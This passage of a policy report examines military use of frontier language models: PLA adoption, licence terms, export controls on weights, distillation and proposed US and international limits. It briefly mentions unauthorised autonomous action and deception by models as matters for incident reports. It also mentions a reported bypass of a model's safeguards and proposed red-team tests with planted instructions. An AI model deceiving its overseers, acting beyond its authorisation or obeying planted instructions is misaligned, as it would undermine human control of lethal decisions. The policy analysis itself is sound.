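Chinese military researchers have doubts about these models too. Cheung and Lau cite experts at an army academy who thought DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small drones. V3 suited the drones better, but it sometimes produced unstable or risky tactical output, including "over-aggressive target assignments". Other evaluators complained of small test samples and results that were hard to reproduce. If these papers reflect opinion inside the PLA, some of its engineers share their Western counterparts' worries about testing.

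### Russia and the rest of the world

The clearest public case involving Russia is a cyberattack. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware that sent plain-language instructions to a Qwen model and ran the commands it returned. CERT-UA attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. The hackers reached the model through Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could have cut them off. They could have avoided that risk by running the weights on their own server.

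The documented users of Chinese models outside China are mostly companies. Airbnb told the House investigators that it ran customised Qwen models on American servers for customer support. A defence contractor could do the same, perhaps without realising it. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A ministry that bought such a product might have an unlabelled Chinese model on its network. The committee chairmen want a standard that would let buyers identify the underlying model, and want Chinese models kept out of federal contract work.

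### What the licences say

Some licences ban military use outright, and others don't mention it.

| Term | Llama 4 | DeepSeek's 2023 licence | MIT licence for DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | Forbidden, unless Meta gives permission | Forbidden "in any way" | No restriction |
| Altered versions | Users may not remove safety measures | Must carry the same restrictions | Must keep the copyright notice |
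| Where disputes go | Courts in California | Courts in Hangzhou, under Chinese law | No clause |

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to follow Meta's use policy and trade law. DeepSeek's licence (2023) is stricter. It bans military use with no exception for any country, and the ban also covers modified copies and models trained on DeepSeek's output.

As a contributor to the forum thread *DeepSeek-R1* noted, DeepSeek applied that licence to its V2 and V3 models but released R1 under the MIT licence. This standard free-software licence lets anyone use the model "without restriction", so a PLA unit that used R1 would not breach it. A unit that used V3 under the 2023 licence would breach a contract with a Chinese company unless DeepSeek had given it permission. DeepSeek didn't answer Reuters' questions about military use.

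### What enforcement would take

To enforce a ban, the developer has to know who broke it. Meta could identify ChatBIT's makers because they published a paper that named Llama. Researchers who wanted to avoid trouble could leave out the model's name, and an intelligence unit would have no reason to publish.

The developer then needs a court with power over the user. Foreign states and their armed forces are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts, with exceptions such as commercial activity, and a Chinese academy could ignore a judgment from California. DeepSeek is, in theory, better placed, because private Chinese firms build many of the PLA's tools and a Hangzhou court could hear a case against one of them. But DeepSeek seems very unlikely to bring such a case or win it.

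Even a developer that won its lawsuit would struggle to get a useful remedy. Damages are difficult to calculate for a product that was free. A judge could order the army to delete its copies, but neither the judge nor the developer could check a classified network to see whether it had. DeepSeek's 2023 licence reserves a right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", but a file of weights contains no mechanism for remote control, and a computer cut off from outside networks couldn't receive the signal anyway.

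Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, which a computer produces through training. If copyright doesn't protect them, the developer has to rely on contract law, and an army that got its copy from a third party may never have agreed to the contract.

### Who obeys a licence anyway

Companies with lawyers, auditors and property in the developer's country usually follow licences. Lockheed Martin can't easily build a product on a model it isn't licensed to use, since a rival or former employee could expose the breach. This is presumably why Meta had to announce an exception before American contractors could use Llama openly. Until then, Meta's ban on military use had probably restrained Lockheed Martin more than it restrained the PLA.

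The same goes for most allied governments, which need to keep buying from American firms. A licence also gives cloud companies that host a model a clear reason to refuse a military customer. It protects the developer's reputation too. Meta could tell reporters that the PLA had no permission, but a company that used the MIT licence could not, because that licence gives everyone permission.

Licences do have these effects, but mostly on the armies that the developer worries about least. The Jamestown Foundation calls the restrictions "paper tigers" when it comes to the PLA, and the ChatBIT case supports that judgment.

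### Does open release help a rival's army?

The military argument against open release is that it gives rivals capable models for free. The developer can't recall the weights if it later discovers a dangerous ability, and users can easily remove the safeguards. Boulanin and colleagues warn that publishing highly capable models could change how states compete in military AI. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) says diplomats have paid little attention to this issue, and it expresses particular concern about Asia.

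Clegg made the opposite argument for Meta. He argued that a common standard for open models would emerge whether or not the United States took part, and that democracies would be better off if it was American. Meta had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but there are independent reasons to take it seriously. An allied army with open weights can keep one version for as long as it likes and retest it whenever it wants, and no foreign supplier can withdraw it.

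William Hannas of Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, doubted in 2024 that anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar". Since then, Chinese open-weight models have become the best available. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that the United States has no open alternative that competes on both price and performance. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen has the largest family of models on Hugging Face, with more than 100,000 derivatives. The newest Llama on Meta's list is still Llama 4, from April 2025. A military clause in Meta's licence therefore restricts a model that the PLA has little reason to want, and buyers in the Chinese tenders described here ask for domestic models.

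This weakens the argument against releasing American models, but only up to a point. An open release helps a rival to the extent that the model is better than what the rival already has. If an American developer published weights no better than Qwen's, the PLA would gain almost nothing. It would gain more from the weights of a leading closed model. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Seven months is a long time in this field, and a licence clause wouldn't stop the PLA from using the better model.

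The gap may already be smaller in hacking. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The House committee notes that five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered that model too dangerous for general release.

China's own forces would probably have had access to Zhipu's model even if the company had not published it. Open release matters more for armed forces in countries without a leading AI developer, and for criminals and insurgents. All of them can now get a capable hacking model for free, and no American company's licence applies to it.

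## Can model weights be controlled as dual-use goods?

A government can put model weights on an export control list, as the United States did in January 2025. But a listing works only on people who apply for licences, and it does little to stop theft, publication or paid access over the internet. The United States never enforced its rule and formally repealed it in November 2026. A month before the repeal, China had proposed a somewhat similar rule.

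### How export control works on a file

Unlike a machine tool, a file can be sent abroad without passing through customs, so the law has to define which acts count as exporting it. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations do this. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them.

Officials list a technology and give it a code, usually with a technical threshold so that the entry covers only the advanced version. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Emailing a listed file to a laboratory abroad counts as an export.

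Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Suppose a developer in San Francisco lets an Indian engineer on a work visa copy a listed model's weights. The developer may need the same licence as if it had sent the weights to India. The rule matters a great deal to AI companies because they employ many foreign researchers.

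### The American rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it was about chips, but it also created entry 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These would have been the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe. Published weights were exempt. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* also describes a licence exception that let companies send listed weights to entities headquartered in allied and partner countries.

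Companies had until 15 May to comply (Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, 2025). On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, saying the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. On the day BIS announced the rule, China's commerce ministry had objected that it would hurt companies worldwide, including American ones (Global Times, *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules*, 2025). No company had to comply with entry 4E091, so there is no record of how well it would have worked.

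The replacement rule took eighteen months and does not cover model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally rescinds the earlier rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that entry 4E091 has been removed. The new rule closes a gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company that couldn't import advanced American chips could still rent them in a third country and train its model there. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre they know will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

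"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 760 would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule could therefore seriously hamper a Chinese developer that wanted to train a frontier model on rented American chips, but it has no effect on a finished model that someone sends abroad.

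### What a threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers

A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed to train a language model at six operations per parameter, or weight, for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. Two of the six go on predicting the next token and about four on working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

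6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is a little over a third of the threshold. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. Even then, the rule would have exempted the model because Meta published its weights.

Training compute appeals to regulators because developers know the figure before testing a model, and officials can check it roughly against the chips and electricity used. But it is a poor guide to military value, and it gets worse as methods improve. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a controlled model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would have an equal in 2027 that took 5 × 10²⁵, and the control would not cover the newer model. Officials could lower the threshold, but it would then also cover older, weaker models trained with less efficient methods.

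The number of training operations also depends on the model's design. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the calculation counts only those in use. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time and is trained on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of Llama's figure, though the newer model might well be better.

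Some military value also comes from work done after the original training. An army can connect a model to its intelligence databases, give it more time to reason, or fine-tune it on its own records, all with little or no extra training compute. The Chinese military chatbot ChatBIT had only 13 billion parameters, and Maven's vision models probably took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The 10²⁶ threshold identifies the strongest general-purpose models, which makes it useful for addressing hacking or weapons science but nearly irrelevant to targeting.

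### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The additions concern models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Companies can export restricted technologies with a licence. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) announced the proposal and opened a consultation until 15 November.

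*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, summarises the annex that sets the technical limits. The annex restricts a model's core technology if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or has abilities that rank among the world's top ten. The ranking condition usefully adjusts as the field advances. But rankings disagree, and a model could leave the restricted list simply because a competitor released a better one.

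Some of the limits for agents measure performance instead of training compute. One covers planning technology that can divide a job into at least 20 steps, with at least 90% of the subtasks succeeding. Performance is closer to what a military buyer cares about, but a success rate depends on the test, and a company could choose hard tasks to avoid the control.

The draft would ban some exports outright, including models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

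The exemptions are wide. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that foreign customers may still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces (connections that let a customer's software send requests to a model). The controls exclude technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, which the commerce ministry's spokesperson described as approval more or less on filing. Rong names four leading Chinese models that meet at least one of the conditions. Three of them are open-weight, so the draft would in practice restrict only the fourth, ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

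The draft therefore applies mainly to private deals. A company would need permission to sell or license restricted technology to a foreigner, or to install an unpublished model on servers abroad. A foreign takeover would also need permission, even if no file crossed a border. Rong traces the concern about takeovers to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the sale in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August.

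The consultation has closed, but the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue. Until they do, companies must register covered exports in advance and give the recipient, destination, use and expected value. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, according to 上游新闻's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026).

Under China's draft, a company would need a licence, which officials might refuse, to install its unpublished model for one foreign defence ministry. If it published the weights instead, it would get an automatic licence, and every defence ministry could download them. The American rule would have made the same distinction. Publication is worth protecting because researchers everywhere benefit from it and officials can at least see what has been released. But as a way to keep a model from a rival's army, the distinction is backwards, and the terms of an open licence won't fix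 that.

### Theft

Export licensing doesn't prevent theft, so the weights also have to be secured. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The basic defences are to let very few people reach the file, encrypt it whenever it isn't in use, and limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold it. A machine limited to one megabit a second would take about six months to send out 2 terabytes, which gives the company some chance of noticing. The limit has to apply to each machine, because a developer that serves millions of customers must send out far more than a megabit a second in total. It also wouldn't stop an employee from copying the file onto a drive.

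Export law can help a little by making a company legally responsible for who sees the weights. Without it, developers' promises to protect the weights, such as those made in Seoul in 2024, are mostly voluntary.

Supplying models to military customers creates more places from which the weights could be stolen. Each government edition on a contractor's servers is another copy to guard, even if the network has no outside connection. An enemy could also capture a smaller model installed in a field headquarters or a drone.

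### Is remote access an export?

Frontier developers mostly sell access to their models without releasing the weights. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to treat that access as an export too, ordering Anthropic to deny it to foreign nationals, wherever they were, for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned AI companies and their customers that they might now need ways to check users' nationality.

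Anthropic said the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards (MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). According to MeriTalk, the department lifted the requirement on 30 June after talks about preventing misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

The department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, even if the item is not on the control list. This letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but it applied to nearly all foreigners and did not explain how the models could be used for military intelligence.

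The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on whether the order was lawful. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a person who types a question never sees the weights, the design or the code. BIS itself had decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. But opening the weights file probably is a release. One company sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the order a week later, and the question remains open.

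The essay's reading of the current regulations is persuasive, but it leaves a gap for military purposes. A foreign intelligence agency that wants documents translated or code checked for weaknesses can use a model without having its weights, so requiring a licence for the weights wouldn't affect it. The developer would have to identify the agency and refuse to serve it, which is difficult if the agency signs up through an ordinary company.

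### Distillation

Remote access can also help a rival build its own model. In distillation, the rival sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The strong model's weights never leave its developer's servers. The copy is imperfect, but making it can take little compute. A million answers of a thousand tokens each make a billion tokens. Training a student model with 100 billion parameters on them takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the American threshold, not counting the student's original training.

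On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in July. Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

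How much distillation has helped Chinese developers is disputed. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has an interest in its version, since Washington would like a cause it can act against and Chinese developers would like credit for their own research.

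The Commerce Department might argue that the risk of distillation makes giving access to a model equivalent to releasing it. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. A determined engineer can sometimes do this, but the deemed-export rule still excludes that version. Congress would probably have to write a new provision for export law to cover distillation. Developers can close accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, but a careful distiller will spread the questions over many accounts.

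### Munition or dual-use item?

The January 2025 rule treated weights as a dual-use item. A stricter government could list them as munitions, alongside missiles and military software. The United States controls dual-use items and munitions under separate systems.

| | Munitions listing | Dual-use listing |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | State Department | Commerce Department |
| Usual reason for listing | Military design or a significant military advantage | Civilian uses with military potential |
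| Sales to allies | Usually need a licence | Often exempt |
| Foreign product with an American part | Generally stays under control | May be free if the American share is small |
| Foreign employees | Usually need a licence to see the technology | Depends on the technology and their nationality |

Under a dual-use listing like entry 4E091, a German bank could have run a listed American model on its own servers without its supplier applying for a licence. Customers using a model over the internet would have noticed no change. Few frontier developers give their weights to anyone, so the listing would probably have reduced sales only modestly, and its benefit would probably have been modest too. It would have mattered most when a developer wanted to install a model for a foreign government outside the allied group, where an official review seems reasonable.

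A munitions listing would be much more disruptive. The German bank's supplier would need a licence, and so might a foreign company that built the model into its own product. Developers would have to keep many of their own staff away from the weights or seek permission for each researcher. Universities, which have many foreign students, would probably avoid listed models. Safety research would also suffer, because outside researchers need the weights to examine a model's internal workings.

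The United States has tried similar controls on encryption software. Until 1996 it treated most strong encryption as a munition, although banks and ordinary computer users needed it. It then moved commercial encryption to the dual-use list and relaxed the controls further in 2000, by which time foreign programmers were writing good encryption of their own. Frontier models are harder to reproduce because training one takes an enormous number of chips, so controls might delay other countries for longer, but Chinese open-weight models are already only months behind the American frontier.

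A government could also apply munitions rules to models adapted for military work and lighter rules to the commercial originals. China's draft does something similar by banning the export of defence agents but only restricting that of large models. This is sensible for an agent that contains secret doctrine or targeting data. But it protects the adaptation much better than the underlying ability, because a foreign army that can get the commercial model can fine-tune it on its own data.

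## What commitments on frontier models in war have been proposed?

Export rules affect who can get a model but don't limit how an army uses it. Engineers, legislators, an international commission and developers' own employees have proposed such limits. Most of the detailed proposals concern the United States, where senators introduced six bills on military AI between March and June 2026. The proposals can be compared by what they apply to (the model, the system or the use), whom they bind, how anyone would notice a breach, and who supports them.

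### A ban on generative AI in weapons

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, the engineer Mary Cummings (2025) calls on governments and other organisations to forbid the use of generative AI to "control, direct, guide or govern any weapon", whether the model runs on the weapon or somewhere else. She argues that these models are inherently unreliable and shouldn't be used where a mistake could kill someone. The ban would last until hallucinations "can be successfully modeled and predicted".

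A model could meet this condition without being perfect, just as engineers who know how often a part fails, and under what load, can design around the failures without preventing them all. But a model that never hallucinates can still leave out an important fact or misread an order. Someone would also have to decide when the condition was met, and an armed force that wanted the weapon would be a poor judge.

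Cummings's ban would not cover decision support. It would apply to a model that turned a commander's words into orders for a fleet of drones, but not to one that recommended which house to bomb, as long as an officer read the recommendation and sent the aircraft. The ban would therefore have changed little about the known uses of language models in the war with Iran. Davidovic considered a wider ban that would include battle management, but thought it unrealistic. The narrower ban is still worth having because it would be easier to agree on before armies come to depend on such weapons.

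### The Slotkin bill

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* on 17 March, two weeks after Hegseth signed the designation of Anthropic. The bill would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis", and using autonomous weapons to apply lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

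The last two bans resemble the limits Anthropic wanted in its contract. The surveillance ban applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", so it would cover personal data bought from brokers.

The ban on autonomous weapons in Senator Slotkin's bill is weaker than its publicity suggests. In *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), the senator's office says the bill would stop the Pentagon from firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization". But the bill takes most of its wording from Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require a person to approve every target. The bill does tie the Pentagon to the January 2023 version of the directive, which matters because President Trump ordered Hegseth on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

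The defence secretary could personally waive the weapons ban for a particular system for up to a year at a time. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver, and that the system was no more likely to produce a result the commander didn't intend than trained human operators doing the same job in the same conditions. Congress would get notice within five days, and again if the system's algorithms, missions or targets changed substantially.

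Comparing the system with people gives testers a measurable standard. Suppose trained operators make a mistake in 2% of engagements. A system with the same error rate would have only about a 5% chance of completing 149 independent trials without a mistake (0.98^149 ≈ 0.049). Testers would therefore need 149 error-free trials in a row to be 95% confident that the system was no worse than the operators, and more if it made any mistakes. They might have to start again whenever the supplier replaced the model.

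They would also need to know how often people make mistakes, but such figures are scarce. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) gives one comparison. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, or 30% in snow, compared with 84% for human analysts. A weapon with those results would fail Slotkin's test, but the test wouldn't apply to Maven because it is a decision-support system.

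The bill contains no penalties and creates no inspector, so Congress would probably learn of a breach from the Pentagon or from a leak. No other senator has co-sponsored it, according to AIP's listing, *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026).

### The annual defence bill

Slotkin's ideas have a better chance as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put AI rules into its draft for fiscal year 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the rules largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted them. According to Just Security, the draft also includes Slotkin's three prohibitions, without the waiver. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

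The Senate rules matter for language models because they cover AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. Commanders and operators would have to be able to supervise the use of force and stop it. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. Its operational test office would check whether systems worked against an enemy who adapts. Liang notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

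The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would require the department to update its directive on autonomous weapons within a year and include AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. That wording would probably cover the language model in Maven. But ARI, an advocacy group that supports the Senate text, complains that the House didn't strengthen the requirements for human control of autonomous weapons.

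By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). The two chambers still have to agree on one text, which usually happens in December or January, and they could drop any of these provisions in the negotiations.

None of the Senate bills specifies how much time or information an officer needs to question a recommendation. Just Security considers this a serious gap, since an officer might have to check hundreds of recommendations quickly. One bill, by Democrat Mark Kelly and Republican Tom Cotton, would at least require the Pentagon to study how AI affects its users' skills, and the committee included that requirement too.

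### Gillibrand's bill and the duty to report

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* goes further than either defence bill. It would treat AI that supports lethal targeting, including "intelligence fusion or target recommendation", as a high-consequence application. An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or someone more senior would have to approve each such application in writing before operational use. Approval would require realistic tests, a legal review, logs, and a record of the system's intended missions and known failures. The Pentagon would notify Congress 15 days before first using a new category of application, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

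The bill would also require companies that supply frontier models to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours if someone steals the weights or poisons the training data. They would have seven days to report newly discovered deception, unauthorised autonomous action or similar behaviour by the model. This would be an improvement, because civilian rules don't require evaluators to pass such findings to the armed forces.

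But Anthropic's reports would mostly describe its own tests, because it can't see what Claude does on a classified network. The Pentagon would have to tell Congress about incidents it discovered itself, which depends on the Pentagon looking for them. No other senators had joined the bill when Gillibrand announced it in June, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). She planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defence bill.

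Some weaker requirements are already law. Under last year's defence act, the Pentagon must develop a standard way to assess AI models by June 2027 and finish assessing its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" means at least 500 users a year. An agent used only by a twenty-person targeting cell might therefore escape assessment, although it could do far more harm than an office chatbot. Many of the models now in service will also be obsolete by 2028, particularly if Hegseth gets new ones within 30 days of release.

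### Standards for testing and use

The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain at the first REAIM summit in 2023. The commission's September 2025 report made five core recommendations to states. The 2026 summit adopted only two of them, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). One is to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and the other is to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life.

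The summit left out the other three: a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts to help states build up knowledge. RSIS finds these omissions unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on their arsenals and new institutions cost money. For general-purpose models, the expert network is the most important omission, because few defence ministries have people who can test a frontier model. Interested states could set up such a network without Russia, China or the United States.

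HCSS (2026), the Dutch think tank that serves as the commission's secretariat, is more positive because the summit's final document refers to the report. It also held a workshop on recording who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed at each stage of a military AI system's life. For a commercial model, such a record would help establish which responsibilities belong to the developer and which to the ministry. But the commission can only advise, and states that ignore it face no consequences.

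*Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, a Stanford policy memo by Solomon, proposes much more specific rules for language models in the American armed forces. A model could not independently nominate or rank targets, change the rules of engagement or start an attack. In a crisis, an officer ranked lieutenant colonel or higher, or a civilian equivalent, would have to approve the model's output and record the prompt, the output and a short justification. Testers would try to trick each model with planted instructions and to make it reveal secrets. Auditors would run it through simulated crises and suspend its use if it failed. An oversight committee within the Defense Department would keep everything the models produced in a central log for at least five years.

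The log is the most valuable part. If investigators of the Minab strike had one, they could check whether a language model had left a warning out of a summary. Storage wouldn't be a problem, since GenAI.mil received 57 million prompts over about five months, or roughly 380,000 a day. But a central log would be an attractive target for spies, and most of it would concern paperwork, so it would make more sense to log targeting first.

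Solomon would require every model in military use to be trained on "pre-cleared and classified datasets". This goes too far because it would exclude all commercial frontier models, which are trained on far more public text than anyone could vet to that standard. Solomon would also make the person who approves a recommendation legally responsible for the outcome, which seems fair only if that person could have found the mistake.

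Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, proposes five safeguards on the website of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The essay belongs to a series by guest authors, and the Center notes that their opinions are not necessarily its own. Getto would require:

- a human in the loop for any lethal or escalatory decision;
- an explanation people can read before anyone acts on a recommendation;
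- records that auditors can check, and publication of cases in which civilians die;
- access for cleared people to a model's internal decision-making;
- no AI in nuclear command and control.

The records and explanations are feasible, but a language model will produce a plausible explanation for almost anything, and it may not be the real reason for the output. The fourth safeguard is beyond current science because researchers can only partly interpret what happens inside a large model. Enforcing it strictly would remove language models from classified work altogether, which is probably more than Getto intends, since the essay calls abandoning military AI unrealistic.

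### Agreements between rivals

Fujimoto and Benz want arms control for military AI, but they concede that diplomats and inspectors don't yet have the tools for it. No physical measurement, like the neutron readings inspectors took from Soviet missiles, can show whether a model will escalate a crisis. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, which evolved over decades, whereas companies lead AI development and may release several new models during a single round of talks.

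The closest precedent discussed, the Biological Weapons Convention, is discouraging. States have never agreed on a formal way to verify compliance with it, partly because research capabilities are so widespread and most of the research also has peaceful uses. Software is even easier to hide and copy.

Fujimoto and Benz propose research on how states could let each other inspect weights, code, training data or logs without giving away secrets. They also suggest monitoring the computing power that goes into military AI. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to risk in military systems than in AI generally, and want researchers to test this. This relationship seems doubtful for language models, because the developer uses most of the computing power before an army gets the model. Monitoring military computers would miss that use.

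Fujimoto and Benz see a more urgent need for ways to communicate after an accident. If an AI-enabled weapon attacks a foreign ship by mistake, the government responsible has to persuade its rival that the attack was unintended and won't happen again, but it may not be able to explain why the system did it. They want governments to agree on how to handle such cases before deploying the weapons. Such an agreement wouldn't require either side to inspect the other's software, so it is probably the most achievable of their ideas.

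Proposals for openness about military AI acknowledge the objection that it can make a country less safe. A foreign inspector who read a targeting agent's logs could learn what it looks for and how to hide from it. Political conditions for such commitments are also poor. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, and the proposed Manchester Compact doesn't mention military use.

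### Pledges by developers and their employees

In 2018 Google DeepMind and more than a hundred other companies pledged not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute organised the pledge, which had no means of enforcement and didn't cover decision support. The reported terms of Google's classified contract don't clearly break it.

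Employees of AI companies have asked for stronger commitments. In 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter urging the company to stop giving armed forces access to its technology. In February 2026, as the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their companies to stand together and refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI signed its contract for classified work around the same time.

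If companies jointly pledged to refuse certain work, it would not go to a competitor, and employees could expose a company that broke the pledge, as the Microsoft leaks showed. But a law would work better than a pledge, because if Congress banned a use, no company would lose a contract to a less scrupulous rival by refusing to support it.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it attaches to | Whom it binds | How a breach would come to light | Support |
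|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings | Weapons controlled by generative AI | States that adopt the ban | Inspection of the weapon's software | A research proposal |
| Slotkin bill | Three uses | The Pentagon | Notices to Congress or leaks | No co-sponsors, but the Senate committee adopted similar bans |
| Senate committee text | Autonomous weapons and targeting AI | The Pentagon | Targeting records and incident reports | Both parties on the committee |
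| Gillibrand bill | Models, systems and uses | The Pentagon and its frontier suppliers | Logs and incident reports | No co-sponsors when announced |
| Global Commission | The whole life of a military AI system | Nobody, unless states adopt its advice | No mechanism | The Dutch government; the summit adopted two of five core recommendations |
| Solomon | Language models and their uses | American forces | Central log and audits | A policy memo |
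| Fujimoto and Benz | Military AI systems | Rival states that reach an agreement | Methods that researchers have yet to develop | A research proposal |
| Shared limits for developers | Uses | Companies that accept them | Employees and leaks | Hundreds of employees |

The American bills and Solomon's memo contain the most specific rules for decision support, but they would bind only the United States. Nothing in the table would yet let one country check whether another was complying.

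### Does existing law already cover every use?

The Pentagon says no new limits are necessary. Its guidelines, it says, already prohibit using AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous decisions to kill someone, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. The law on attacks also applies whatever software an officer has used. A new list of prohibitions could do harm if people took it to mean that everything else was allowed.

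At a Senate hearing, Slotkin told Pentagon nominees almost the opposite: "We have really no guidelines for you all, really no law", Newswav reported. Both positions are exaggerated. The law on attacks does apply, but it doesn't require the Pentagon to save a model's prompts, report its failures to Congress or test it again after an update. Department policy could require all this, but the department can change its own policy.

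Supporters of existing law have a better argument about enforcement. A government that doesn't investigate itself properly under the current rules may not do so under new ones either. That is a good reason to prefer proposals that create logs and incident reports over those that restate principles, because courts, legislators and later governments can examine the records.

### Would limits help rivals?

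The other main objection is that American limits wouldn't bind China. Hegseth's strategy says "speed wins", and even Slotkin's office says the United States must win the AI race. A side that waits for an under secretary's approval could lose a battle to one that deploys immediately.

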